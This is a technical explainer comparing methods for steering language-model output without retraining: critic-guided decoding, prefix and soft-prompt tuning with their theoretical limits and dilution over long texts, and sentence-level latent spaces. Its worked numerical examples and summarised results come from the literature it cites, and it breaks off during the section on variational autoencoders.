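# Steering text generation without retraining the model: latent-space control, critic-guided decoding and prefix tuning compared

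## What does it mean to control a language model without changing its weights?

In natural language processing, controllable text generation means making a language model produce text with chosen properties, such as a positive tone, a given topic or the absence of abuse. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. Models from 2019 had hundreds of millions of weights, and some recent ones have hundreds of billions. Further training can change the model's behaviour, but it takes data and computing power, often produces a separate copy of the model for each purpose, and can damage abilities it was not meant to change. Many methods therefore leave the weights unchanged and add a small external component instead.

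Suppose a user gives a model the opening words "The film" and wants a positive review about sport. Sentiment and topic are two aspects of the text, and "positive" and "sport" are the desired attributes. The pretrained model, with its weights frozen, is the base model, and anything added to produce an attribute is a controller. The survey *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls control of such attributes "attribute control" or "soft control". "Hard control" covers exact requirements such as a keyword, a format or a length. A few lines of code can check for a keyword, whereas the positivity of a review is a matter of degree. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) therefore defines an attribute as a map from text to a score or a label, so a user might ask for a probability of positive sentiment above 0.75. It reserves "control" for methods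 that guarantee a result within a stated range and uses "steering" for methods that only push towards it, but most of the literature uses the two words interchangeably.

### How a model writes, token by token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. A sampling procedure picks one token, appends it, and the computation starts again. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text x made of tokens x₁ to xₙ is the product of the steps:

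p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a single generation step with a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model gives "Canberra" the highest probability but leaves some for Melbourne, Sydney and Perth, so random sampling sometimes produces a wrong city. Always taking the most likely token avoids that but tends to produce repetitive text. Users can move between these two methods by changing the temperature, a number that divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. The lower the temperature, the more probability goes to the most likely token.

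The model computes those probabilities by passing the text so far through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer then computes a new vector for that token from the previous layer's output. These new vectors are called activations. The model that Keskar and colleagues trained had 48 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers, so it computed 48 activations for each token. A final matrix turns the last activation into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials.

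Information passes from one token to another through attention. In each layer the model computes three further vectors from a token's activation: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and uses the results to weight the values:

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where the weights wᵢⱼ are the softmax of qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the key vectors. If the current token is "was" in "The film was", the weights might be 0.1 for "The", 0.6 for "film" and 0.3 for "was", and the result is the three values mixed in those proportions. Real models run many such comparisons in parallel in every layer. Efficient software stores the keys and values because later steps reuse them. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) point out in *Plug and Play Language Models* that the past affects future predictions only through this store.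 Changing the stored keys and values therefore changes what comes next, even though the words already written stay the same.

### The distribution that a controller aims at

The usual statement of the goal is to sample from p(x | a), the probability of a text x given that it has attribute a. The joint probability of x and a can be written in two ways, as p(x) p(a | x) or as p(a) p(x | a). Setting them equal and dividing by p(a) gives Bayes' rule, and since p(a) is the same for every text, it drops out as a constant:

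p(x | a) ∝ p(x) · p(a | x)

The base model already supplies the first factor, the probability of the text. A classifier estimates the second, the probability that a given text counts as positive. Suppose the base model would write a lukewarm review with probability 0.03 and a warm one with probability 0.01, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 of being positive. The products are 0.006 and 0.009. The lukewarm review was three times as likely as the warm one under the base model, but with control the warm review is 1.5 times as likely as the lukewarm one.

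Under this formula, control should also preserve the base model's relative odds between any two texts with the same classifier score. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, explain why this matters using the example of a translation system, where formal English is useless if it loses the meaning of the Spanish original.

Rejection sampling draws exact samples from p(x | a) without a controller. The base model writes complete texts, and those without the attribute are thrown away. Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs. If one in twenty continuations of "The film" is both positive and about sport, each usable review takes twenty drafts on average, and each further requirement multiplies that number. Dathathri and colleagues tried a related method, in which unmodified GPT-2 (a 2019 model from OpenAI) wrote several drafts and an attribute model picked the best. Human annotators found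 the wanted topic in 15.8 per cent of the picks, against 11.1 per cent for single drafts. For sentiment the share rose from 19.3 to 41.5 per cent, because selection can only find what the base model produces fairly often, and positive and negative passages were already common among the drafts.

Bayes' rule applies equally to a single step:

p(next token | text so far, a) ∝ p(next token | text so far) · p(a | text so far and next token)

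Suppose the base model, considering only two words to follow "The film was", gives "dull" a probability of 0.6 and "thrilling" 0.4. Suppose also that the finished review has a 0.1 chance of being positive if the next word is "dull" and a 0.8 chance if it is "thrilling". Multiplying each word's probability by its chance of leading to a positive review gives 0.06 and 0.32, which rescale to about 0.16 and 0.84. The chance of a positive review is hard to calculate because the rest of the review hasn't been written yet, so a network called a critic is trained to estimate it.

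For two attributes a and b, we can multiply by both classifiers' probabilities, p(a | x) · p(b | x), if the attributes are independent given the text x. This assumption is nearly harmless for a finished review, because the text determines both attributes. It matters more halfway through a sentence, because a continuation about sport may also be more likely to be cheerful.

### From control codes to fixed models

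The most direct way to obtain p(x | a) is to train a model on it, as Keskar and colleagues did in 2019. They trained a model of 1.63 billion weights for about two weeks on 256 processor cores, using 140 gigabytes of text in which a control code such as "Reviews" or "Horror" preceded each passage. The codes worked, but users could not add one later without more training. Within months, Dathathri and colleagues had attached small attribute models to a frozen GPT-2 of 345 million weights, training only about a thousand parameters per attribute. Researchers had already shifted the tone of generated text in 2017 by fixing the value of a single unit, the "sentiment neuron". *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced prefix tuning, and Yang and Klein introduced their critic the same year. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) described the wider move from fine-tuning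 models to prompting them as a sea change. Editing activations grew out of interpretability research, which had used such edits to probe how models work. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) now argues that it should be recognized alongside fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting models. In the paper's count of conference abstracts from 2020 to 2025, the share on editing activations grew while prompting became the main focus.

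### Where a controller can act

Cheng and Amo Alonso write the base model as a chain of functions, one per layer, applied to the text so far. Without changing any of these functions, someone can intervene at the input, inside each layer's attention, on the activations passed between layers, or on the probabilities at the end.

| Place | What the controller changes | Access needed | What training produces |
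|---|---|---|---|
| Input, as words | The prompt | Sending text | Nothing |
| Input, as vectors | Adds a soft prompt at the embedding layer | The embedding layer, and gradients during training | The soft prompt |
| Attention | Adds a prefix of keys and values in every layer | Keys and values, and gradients during training | The prefix |
| Activations | Shifts the vectors in chosen layers | Reading and writing activations | Nothing, a vector or a probe, depending on the method |
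| Output | Reweights next-token probabilities | Logits | The critic |

The choice of method often depends on access to the model before it depends on quality. A customer of a service that returns only finished text can only write prompts and reject drafts. If the service exposes the logits, the customer can also use a critic, and Yang and Klein count it as an advantage that the same critic works with any other base model that splits text into the same tokens. Prefixes and activation edits require access to the model itself, and they are specific to that model because they consist of vectors in its internal format.

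Some methods that leave a language model's weights unchanged still require training. Li and Liang's prefix for turning data tables into sentences had only about 0.1 per cent as many parameters as the model, but to fit it they had to compute gradients through the whole frozen model. They trained keys and values in every layer because a vector placed only at the input can act only through the layers above it, which makes it less expressive. One family of activation edits needs no optimisation. Its users run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and take the difference between the activations. A probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from activations, needs some training, but less than a prefix.

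The surveys classify these methods differently, so where a method intervenes is a safer guide than its label. Liang and colleagues classify prefix tuning as prompt engineering, while Ostermann and colleagues classify it as parameter-efficient fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues treat the gradient method of Dathathri and colleagues as a decoding-time intervention, whereas Cheng and Amo Alonso treat it as activation editing. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) divides all inference-time methods into prompting, latent space manipulation and decoding algorithms.

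### Two things called latent space

"Latent space" has two meanings in this literature, and they call for different tools. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for the space of a language model's own hidden states, the activations described above. Training to predict the next token organises that space but does not impose a particular geometry on it. The survey contrasts this with the latent spaces of image and video generators, which come from training a network to compress its input and rebuild it. Those spaces are relatively smooth, so a point halfway between two encoded pictures usually decodes to a plausible picture.

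Sentences can have a latent space too. A separately trained encoder compresses each sentence into one vector in this space, and a decoder turns the vector back into words. In *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022), the decoder is a frozen language model that receives the vector through a prefix. An invertible map links the latent space to a prior space with a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian. The method picks a point in the prior space and maps it back to the latent space, and the language model generates text from the resulting vector.

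For the film review, "positive" in the first sense might be a direction in which we push the layer 20 activation of "was" and then of every later token. In the second sense, it is a region of points that each represent a complete sentence. Liang and colleagues use "latent space manipulation" for both, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone which one a paper is about.

### How researchers measure the result

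Attribute relevance is the share of outputs that a classifier labels with the wanted attribute, such as positive sentiment. The figure depends heavily on the judge. In the sentiment tests of Dathathri and colleagues, an external classifier found the target sentiment in 52.2 per cent of the uncontrolled GPT-2's outputs, while human annotators found it in only 19.3 per cent. The annotators could answer "neither", whereas a classifier that must choose between positive and negative will presumably assign the target label about half the time to text with no sentiment.

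Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a reference language model. It is the inverse of the probability per token, averaged geometrically:

perplexity = (1/p₁ · 1/p₂ · … · 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

If a reference model assigns the tokens of a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the text has a perplexity of 256^(1/4), or 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Researchers usually treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but this can be misleading. When Yang and Klein scored second lines for couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets, GPT-2's lines had a mean perplexity of 44.3 and Shakespeare's own 333.8, because the reference model assigned higher probabilities to modern English. Perplexity can also miss a loss of fluency. In one variant that Dathathri and colleagues tested for sentiment, human ratings of fluency fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5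 while perplexity stayed at about 42.

Distinctness measures how many different word sequences the outputs contain, relative to their length. "Good film good film" has two different words among four, so its Dist-1 is 0.5. Dist-2 and Dist-3 do the same for pairs and triples of consecutive words, but papers calculate them differently. The example has two different pairs among three, so its Dist-2 is 0.67 by the formula of Liang and colleagues. Yang and Klein divide by the number of words instead, which would give 0.5. Scores also rise when there are fewer samples, because they overlap less, so comparisons need equal numbers of samples.

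KL divergence compares two probability distributions directly. For a controlled distribution q and the base distribution p it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · ln(q(x) / p(x))

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only if the two are identical. If the base model gives "good" and "bad" 0.5 each and the controlled model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, about 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the direction matters.

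A controller that always delivers an attribute must diverge from the base model by a minimum amount, measured over whole texts. If the base model produces a yes-or-no attribute with probability p(a), exact conditioning discards every text without the attribute and divides the probability of each remaining text by p(a). For every remaining text, ln(q/p) is then −ln p(a), so the divergence is also −ln p(a). The base model produces a positive review about sport in one draft in twenty, which gives a divergence of ln 20, or 3.0 nats. No controller that always delivers such a review can have a smaller divergence.

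## How does a learned prefix control an attribute, and what can it not do?

To get a positive review from a base model, a user can write "Very positive:" before the opening words, and every later token then attends to the keys and values of that phrase. Prefix tuning trains the keys and values directly instead of computing them from words. These vectors need not correspond to any word, so gradient descent can adjust them in small steps, which it can't do with a choice between whole words.

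### Training a prefix

Li and Liang store a prefix as a matrix with one row per prefix position. Each row holds one key and one value for every layer. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each key or value has 1,024 numbers, so a row contains 2 · 24 · 1,024 = 49,152 numbers. Five rows contain 245,760, which is consistent with the 250,000 parameters they report for two of their three data sets.

During training, the rows sit in the model's store of keys and values ahead of the first real token. The frozen model then processes an input x, such as a table of facts about a restaurant, and assigns a probability to each token of the description y that a person wrote for it. The loss is the usual one for language models:

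L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | prefix, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Training changes only the prefix.

When Li and Liang updated the matrix directly, training was unstable and the results were slightly worse. They instead trained a narrower matrix, with 512 numbers per row for the table tasks, and a feed-forward network that expands each row to its full width. After training, they computed and saved the full matrix, then discarded the narrow matrix and the network. The often-quoted 0.1 per cent of parameters therefore refers to the parameters saved, not those trained. Even a single layer that expands 512 numbers to 49,152 has 25 million weights, about a hundred times the number of values in the five saved rows.

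When training examples were scarce, starting the prefix from random values gave poor and erratic results. Starting from the activations of real words worked much better, even when the words were unrelated to the task, such as "elephant". Longer prefixes helped up to about 10 positions for tables and 200 for summaries. Beyond that, the training loss kept falling while test scores dipped, a sign of overfitting.

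Li and Liang also compared the prefix with a soft prompt, which is trained only at the embedding layer. They tested both on restaurant descriptions using BLEU, a score out of 100 for the overlap of short word sequences with human-written texts. The full prefix scored 69.7. The soft prompt scored 48.1 with one vector, 62.2 with ten and 61.9 with twenty, so extra vectors at the input did not make up for the lack of access to the upper layers. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) ranks written prompts, soft prompts and prefixes by power. Every written prompt is equivalent to some soft prompt, and every soft prompt to some prefix, but the reverse does not hold. Any limit on prefixes therefore also applies to soft prompts and written prompts.

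### The results of 2021

On the restaurant descriptions, the prefix did slightly better than fine-tuning all of GPT-2's weights, which scored 68.2. It did worse than fine-tuning on summarisation. Li and Liang tested this on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with short summaries, using BART, a model with a separate encoder for the input. They measured ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with the reference. Fine-tuning scored 37.25, a prefix with 2 per cent as many parameters as the model scored 36.05, and one with 0.1 per cent scored 35.05.

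Prefixes did better than fine-tuning on unseen topics. On five subject categories that were absent from one data set's training portion, the medium GPT-2 scored 45.6 BLEU with a prefix and 27.7 after fine-tuning. The gap was much smaller for the large GPT-2, which scored 47.7 with a prefix and 43.1 after fine-tuning. Summarisers trained on news and tested on sport scored 31.51 with a prefix and 30.26 with fine-tuning. Adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model, worked about as well as prefixes on unseen topics. Li and Liang suggested that leaving the pretrained weights unchanged helped, but they called the reason an open question.

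One copy of the base model can handle requests from many users in the same batch, even if each request uses a different prefix, because only the stored keys and values differ.

### One prefix per attribute

Li and Liang trained one prefix for each task. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (2021) kept the task prefix and added others for properties of each input, with less than 2 per cent extra parameters in total. Qian, Dong and colleagues dropped the task prefix in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes* (2022) and trained one prefix for each attribute, such as positive or negative sentiment. To generate positive text, a user loads the positive prefix, enters a prompt such as "The film" and samples as usual, at close to the base model's speed.

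The obvious way to train the positive prefix is to apply the language-model loss to positive reviews. The trouble is that positive and negative reviews have a lot in common. Both mention actors, plots and endings, and a prefix can lower its loss considerably by making the model write like a film reviewer of any opinion. Qian and colleagues therefore trained all the prefixes of an aspect together and added a second loss. For a training text x with attribute y, the total is

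L = ω₁ · L_LM + ω₂ · L_d

L_LM = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, prefix y)

L_d = − log [ p(x | prefix y) / Σ p(x | prefix y′) ]

The sum in L_d runs over every attribute y′ of the aspect, including y, and ω₁ and ω₂ weight the two losses. The formula assumes that all attributes are equally common.

Suppose a warm review has a probability of four in a billion under the positive prefix and one in a billion under the negative prefix. The fraction in L_d is 4/5, and the loss is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If an update halves the review's probability under the negative prefix, the fraction rises to 4/4.5 and the loss falls to 0.12. L_LM for this review stays the same because it depends only on the positive prefix. L_d falls only when the review becomes more likely under the positive prefix relative to the negative one. Using L_LM alone is equivalent to training each prefix separately with Li and Liang's method.

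The second loss helped most when the model had to avoid something. Qian and colleagues found that plain prefixes gave some control of sentiment and topic but were less effective against toxicity. Their explanation is that a non-toxic text must avoid certain words in certain contexts, and a loss computed only on clean comments gives the model no examples of what to avoid. The second loss also greatly improved results when they trained 14 topics at once. On two easier tests in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023), contrastive training raised attribute relevance from 71.9 to 78.7 per cent for sentiment but only from 84.8 to 85.8 per cent for topic.

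Contrastive prefixes need little data, and still gave good control when trained on 24 labelled examples per attribute. Qian and colleagues also tried training without labels, using an encoder that assigned each text to one of two prefixes. They then had to read the outputs to find out which attribute each prefix produced. The prefixes trained this way reduced toxicity and produced positive text, but they were bad at producing negative text, possibly because the encoder had sorted the training reviews by something other than sentiment.

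By Bayes' rule, the fraction inside L_d is the probability that the text x has attribute y. A set of contrastive prefixes can therefore also classify text, and some critics are built this way.

### What happens inside an attention layer

A short derivation shows how a prefix acts on a single attention layer. Take the query q of the current token, and for each position j write eⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d), the exponentiated score before the softmax divides by the total. Let X be the sum of eⱼ over the input tokens, which here means everything in the text so far, and let P be the sum over the prefix vectors. Without the prefix, the output of the layer is

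z = (Σ eⱼvⱼ over the input) / X

With the prefix, both sums gain terms:

z′ = (Σ eⱼvⱼ over the input + Σ eⱼvⱼ over the prefix) / (X + P)

The first sum equals X · z. The second equals P · u, where u is the average of the prefix's values, weighted by their scores. If we define the prefix's share of the total attention weight as a = P / (X + P), the result is

z′ = (1 − a) · z + a · u

The new output lies on the straight line between the original output and the prefix's contribution, and the prefix's share a determines how far along. In the earlier example, "The film was", the token "was" gave the three words weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A prefix with a share of 0.4 would reduce these to 0.06, 0.36 and 0.18, so "film" would still get twice the weight of "was" and six times that of "The".

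The denominator of a, the combined weight of the prefix vectors, must include the input's terms. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the correct attention formula but leave X out of the denominator when they rewrite it in this form. Taken literally, their equation makes a equal to 1 for every input, so the input would have no influence. Their argument about how the share changes with length works once X is restored. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the formula with the full denominator.

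If every vector has the same score, the prefix's share, a, is its proportion of all the vectors. With 10 prefix vectors and 10 input tokens, a = 10/20 = 0.5. With 1,000 input tokens, the share is 10/1,010, or about 0.01. Training can raise the prefix's scores, but this also increases its share for short inputs. If each prefix vector scores ten times as much as an input token after exponentiation, the share rises to 0.09 with 1,000 input tokens, but with 10 it is 0.91, and the layer's output hardly reflects what the user wrote.

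In practice, attention scores are far from equal, so the number of vectors in a prefix is a poor guide to its share of attention. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) reports that in a soft prompt of 500 vectors, about twenty received most of the prompt's attention.

### Old skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues concluded from this arithmetic that, within one layer and for the same inputs to that layer, a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the input tokens, because it multiplies every input token's weight by the same factor, 1 − a. It can only shrink the original output and add a bias, a vector whose direction the prefix's values determine. That direction is fixed if there is one prefix vector and can vary within an n-dimensional space if there are n. In the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, however, the division of attention among the prefix vectors hardly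 depended on the input, so most of that freedom went unused. They suspect a conflict in training, because the same vector must both attract attention through its key and supply a useful direction through its value.

Fine-tuning has no such restriction, since it can change the matrices that produce queries and keys. To test whether this difference matters, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 per cent of the time. When they tried to adapt it to sort in descending order, fine-tuning reached 85 per cent accuracy and a prefix reached 0. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could make it start with the largest.

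Prefixes worked well when the model had already learned the task. Petrov and colleagues trained another small model on four tasks in equal proportions: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. Nothing in the input indicated the task, so the model performed each one about a quarter of the time. With a single-vector prefix, it performed the chosen task 90 to 98 per cent of the time. The prefix's bias apparently selected the task, since the attention layer's activations formed a separate cluster for each task when a prefix was present but bore no relation to the task that followed when it was absent.

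A prefix could also combine skills. On a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix of 12 vectors learned to sort the digits and then add one with 93 per cent accuracy, although the model had not been trained on the two together. Prefix tuning reached only 1 per cent when the task was to replace each digit with the number of times it occurs. Too few trainable parameters cannot explain this failure, because LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the frozen weight matrices, reached 92 per cent on the counting task with the same number of parameters.

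This limit matters little for most attributes. Web text contains many enthusiastic reviews and sports reports, so for a model trained on large amounts of it, a prefix only has to select among things the model already does. A prefix would probably fail on an attribute that requires a new way of relating words to one another, such as a private code in which each sentence must depend on a count of letters in the previous one. The limit also offers some protection, because the base model's skills remain intact and return when the user removes the prefix.

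### Fixed attention or dilution?

The theorem covers one layer, and modern models have dozens. In the second layer, the inputs already contain the bias from the first, so the attention there can change. Petrov and colleagues worked out how, for two attention layers with nothing between them. Let tᵢ and tⱼ be the first layer's original outputs for tokens i and j, u the prefix's value vector, and H the matrix that turns two such vectors into an attention score. If the prefix has the same share a for every token, the new score between i and j is

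(1 − a)² · tᵢᵀHtⱼ + a(1 − a) · uᵀHtⱼ + terms that are the same for every j

Terms that are the same for every j cancel in the softmax, leaving a weakened version of the original score and an added term that depends only on token j. A prefix could thus make words of praise more prominent for every later token, but it could not create a new link between particular pairs of tokens, such as each pronoun and its verb. The feed-forward layers of a real model complicate these effects, and Petrov and colleagues left open how far these limits apply to large models.

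Wang and colleagues took up that question in 2025 and agreed that prefixes perform poorly on recent models. With one training example per class, a prefix of 32 vectors on LLaMA2-7B-Chat correctly identified the emotion in 5.6 per cent of Reddit comments, compared with 36.2 per cent for LoRA and 3.6 per cent for guessing among the 28 labels. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct the gap was smaller, with 21.2 per cent for the prefix and 26.8 for LoRA. But they rejected the explanation. When they removed the prefix's share from the last layer's attention weights and rescaled the rest, the pattern among the input tokens looked clearly different from that of the base model. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, LoRA's activations scored 0.998 against the base model's and the prefix's scored 0.824, so the prefix changed the model more even though it performed worse.

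This evidence does not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. The attention maps came from one text in each of two data sets. The similarity measure compares activations, and the formula for z′ shows that a prefix changes these even when relative attention stays the same. Changed patterns in the upper layers do not contradict the theorem either, since Petrov and colleagues predicted them. It remains disputed whether the changes a prefix can make are the useful ones.

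Wang and colleagues blame the prefix's share of attention, a, instead. When the prefix is long compared with the input, the input has too little influence, and when the input is long, the prefix loses its effect. Li and Liang's earlier results fit this account. Their news articles averaged 431 words, 17 times the length of their tables, which puts the tables at about 25 words. The best prefix length was 200 for summarising the articles and 10 for describing the tables. If every position received the same attention score, the prefix's share would be about 0.3 in both tasks. But summarisation is also the harder task and may simply need more parameters.

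The proposed repair takes the prefix out of the softmax. PrefixMemory-Tuning replaces the formula for z′ with

z′ = z + φ(q)ᵀM

where M is a trained matrix and φ a simple non-linear function of the query. The original output z keeps its full weight, and the added term does not shrink as the text grows. On three classification tasks and two models, the method scored 29.4 percentage points more than prefix tuning on average and 8.1 more than LoRA. With 50,000 training examples for mathematical reasoning, it solved 62.5 per cent of the Minerva-Math problems, against 23.9 for LoRA.

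These gains are large, but they don't confirm the diagnosis, because the repair both removes the competition for attention weight and replaces a few key and value vectors with a full matrix. Wang and colleagues found that the bias from M spreads over many more dimensions than the bias from a prefix. They did not test a version that removes the competition but keeps the original vectors, and they did not vary the length of the text on its own. Their tests also measured correct answers and general preference, so we don't know whether the method would keep generated text to a given tone or topic.

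### What a prompt can express in principle

In theory, prompts can be very expressive if the transformer has suitable weights. Petrov and colleagues proved that a transformer exists that can output any sequence of N tokens when given the right single soft-prompt vector. A single written token could select at most as many sequences as there are tokens in the vocabulary. They also proved that one vector can specify any mapping from single-token inputs to replies. They later showed that, with the right pretrained weights, a transformer with a prefix can approximate any function from sequences to sequences.

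In these proofs, the mathematician designs the model's weights and the prompt together. The soft vector encodes the answers, and the model looks them up without needing new attention patterns. A user of prefix tuning starts with a model trained on text, which may not contain such a mechanism. Still, existing models can use some of the extra capacity of soft vectors. When Petrov and colleagues prompted LLaMA-7B with each of its 32,000 tokens in turn, it gave 24,426 different completions. When they prompted it with a single trained soft vector instead, they found 46,812 different ten-token sequences, and their search was not exhaustive.

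Written prompts are weaker even in theory. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that no fixed transformer can solve every task using prompts whose length is bounded by a polynomial in the length of the answers. They also found that a prompt much shorter than the task will, with high probability, not make a model succeed if it fails without the prompt. A much longer one will, also with high probability, lead to the same answer for all questions with the same length and last token. The theorems concern worst cases and random tasks, but they resemble the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe.

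Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, tested the limits on a model whose ideal behaviour they could calculate. They trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose bias was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to estimate the chance of heads as (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2), and the networks came close to it. They then froze the networks and trained prompts for a new target. They call their methods prefix-tuning, but they added the trained vectors only at the input, which makes the vectors soft prompts in the sense used here.

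The first target was a single coin that lands heads 20 per cent of the time. A soft prompt of six vectors made the frozen transformer predict it as well as possible. The researchers also tried every sequence of six ordinary flips, and none did so. The formula gives an estimate of 2/8, or 0.25, after one head in six flips and 1/8 after no heads, so no sequence gives exactly 0.20. The soft vectors could put the network into a state that no real sequence of that length produces.

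The second target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20 per cent chance of heads and the other with 80 per cent. Each sequence used one coin, chosen with equal probability. None of the prompts tested reached the optimum, not even soft prompts of 25 vectors, but LoRA and fine-tuning all the weights both did.

The reason is that a prompt works like evidence. If all biases start out equally likely, any series of flips leads to a distribution over the bias with a single peak, but the mixture needs two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose that ten of the first twenty flips are heads and the next flip is heads too. Someone who knows about the two coins now thinks the 80 per cent coin is four times as likely as the other, and puts the chance of another head at 0.68. The formula for unknown coins gives 12/23, or 0.52. A prompt could switch the network from one way of reacting to the other only by changing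 how it learns from flips, and evidence about the bias does not do that.

Strictly, the argument applies only to prompts made of real flips, because soft vectors lie outside anything the network saw in training. Soft prompts also failed, but this was shown only in experiments on small networks, and Genewein and colleagues did not test prefixes with keys and values in every layer. Yet a soft prompt brought an *untrained* transformer fairly close to the optimum for the mixture, though its predictions deteriorated quickly beyond the 50 flips used in tuning. The limit therefore depends on what the network learned in pretraining, not on the architecture alone.

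An attribute such as "positive" is like the single coin. A request for reviews of which half are enthusiastic throughout and half are scathing throughout is like the mixture, and a single soft prompt may produce lukewarm or wavering reviews instead. This is easy to fix, at least when the components are known, by training one prompt for each and choosing between them at random before generating each text.

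### Keeping an attribute through a long text

Dilution matters for attribute control because the model's own output becomes part of its input. A prefix that starts with a share of 0.5 loses some of that share with every token the model writes. Most tests would miss this because they usually stop after 20 to 50 tokens.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LaPA²*, measured the effect on the medium GPT-2 in texts of up to 512 tokens. The prefix's total attention weight fell roughly in inverse proportion to the length, as the formula predicts when the average scores of prefix and text stay in a constant ratio. They also tried a remedy that needs no training, adding α · ln(l / m) to the score of each of the m prefix vectors before the softmax, where l is the total number of vectors including the prefix. This multiplies each exponentiated score by (l / m)^α. With equal scores, 10 prefix vectors,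 1,000 input tokens and α = ½, the prefix's share of attention rises from 0.01 to 0.09. With α = 1, it would stay near one half however long the text became.

Their sentiment tests used written instructions, so the evidence on learned prefixes comes from the topic tests, which used prefixes of 20 vectors. The table shows the percentage of texts in which a classifier found the wanted topic. Air-Decoding uses prefixes as a classifier to reweight the next token, while FreeCtrl adjusts activations without a prefix.

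| Method | 64 tokens | 512 tokens | 512 tokens with rescaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prefix | 70.8 | 70.3 | 72.2 |
| Contrastive prefixes | 88.7 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.2 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| FreeCtrl | 74.4 | 63.0 | not applicable |

Contrastive prefixes lost almost 20 points, which erased their advantage over plain prefixes. The loss was concentrated late in the text. When Yang and colleagues split the 512-token outputs of Air-Decoding in half, 88.2 per cent of the first halves had the right topic, but only 74.9 per cent of the second halves did.

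Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the plain prefix was diluted in the same way and lost almost nothing. One possible reason is that a text about sport stays on the subject because the model continues what it has already written. Repetition may have helped too, since the share of different three-word sequences in the plain prefix's outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.56, a steeper drop than for the other two prefix methods. FreeCtrl also lost 11 points, although it has no prefix to dilute. Rescaling recovered only about a quarter of the contrastive prefixes' loss and raised perplexity from 22.8 to 33.4. A stronger correction might recover more, but it would also bring back the risk that the prefix crowds out the text.

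Larger models may behave differently. Yang and colleagues placed the written instruction "Very nontoxic:" before provocative openings on LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Average toxicity was slightly lower at 512 tokens than at 64, such as 36.5 against 38.2 on the larger model. They gave no figures for text without the instruction, so the control may have weakened while the text became milder for other reasons. They also did not test learned prefixes on models of this size in a comparable way. Someone who needs a steady tone over several pages therefore has to test the prefix at that length and score the last part of the text separately, because good control early in the text can hide a later loss of control in the overall score.

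## How does a latent space of sentences with a simple prior give control?

A prefix trained for positive sentiment is one fixed set of vectors, so every positive text is generated from the same vectors. But a reviewer who liked a film's acting writes a different sentence from one who liked its music. A second family of methods trains a network that can make a separate prefix, or some similar input, for every sentence. Users then control the text by choosing a point in a space of sentences.

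### From a sentence to a vector and back

PriorControl, the method of *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space*, uses a simple version of this construction. An encoder based on BERT, a pretrained model for reading text, turns a sentence s into a vector x of 768 numbers. A small network expands x into a prefix of 20 positions for the medium GPT-2, which makes 20 · 49,152 = 983,040 numbers. The frozen GPT-2 then has to reproduce the sentence, and training adjusts the encoder and the small network to minimise

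L_R = − Σ log p(s | prefix(x)), where x = encode(s)

The vector is GPT-2's only information about the words still to come, so it has to encode what the sentence is about and, usually, whether the writer liked the film. Picking a vector for a new text is hard because most points in a 768-dimensional space don't correspond to any sentence.

Good reconstruction does not solve this problem. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together in this way) that reproduced its input almost perfectly but was practically useless for generation, because a tiny error in the vector could make the decoder write something unrelated.

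The usual remedy is a variational autoencoder. For each sentence, the encoder produces a mean and a width for every coordinate, and the decoder receives a random vector z drawn from that small Gaussian cloud. The loss is

L_VAE = − E[log p(s | z)] + KL(q(z | s) ‖ N(0, I))

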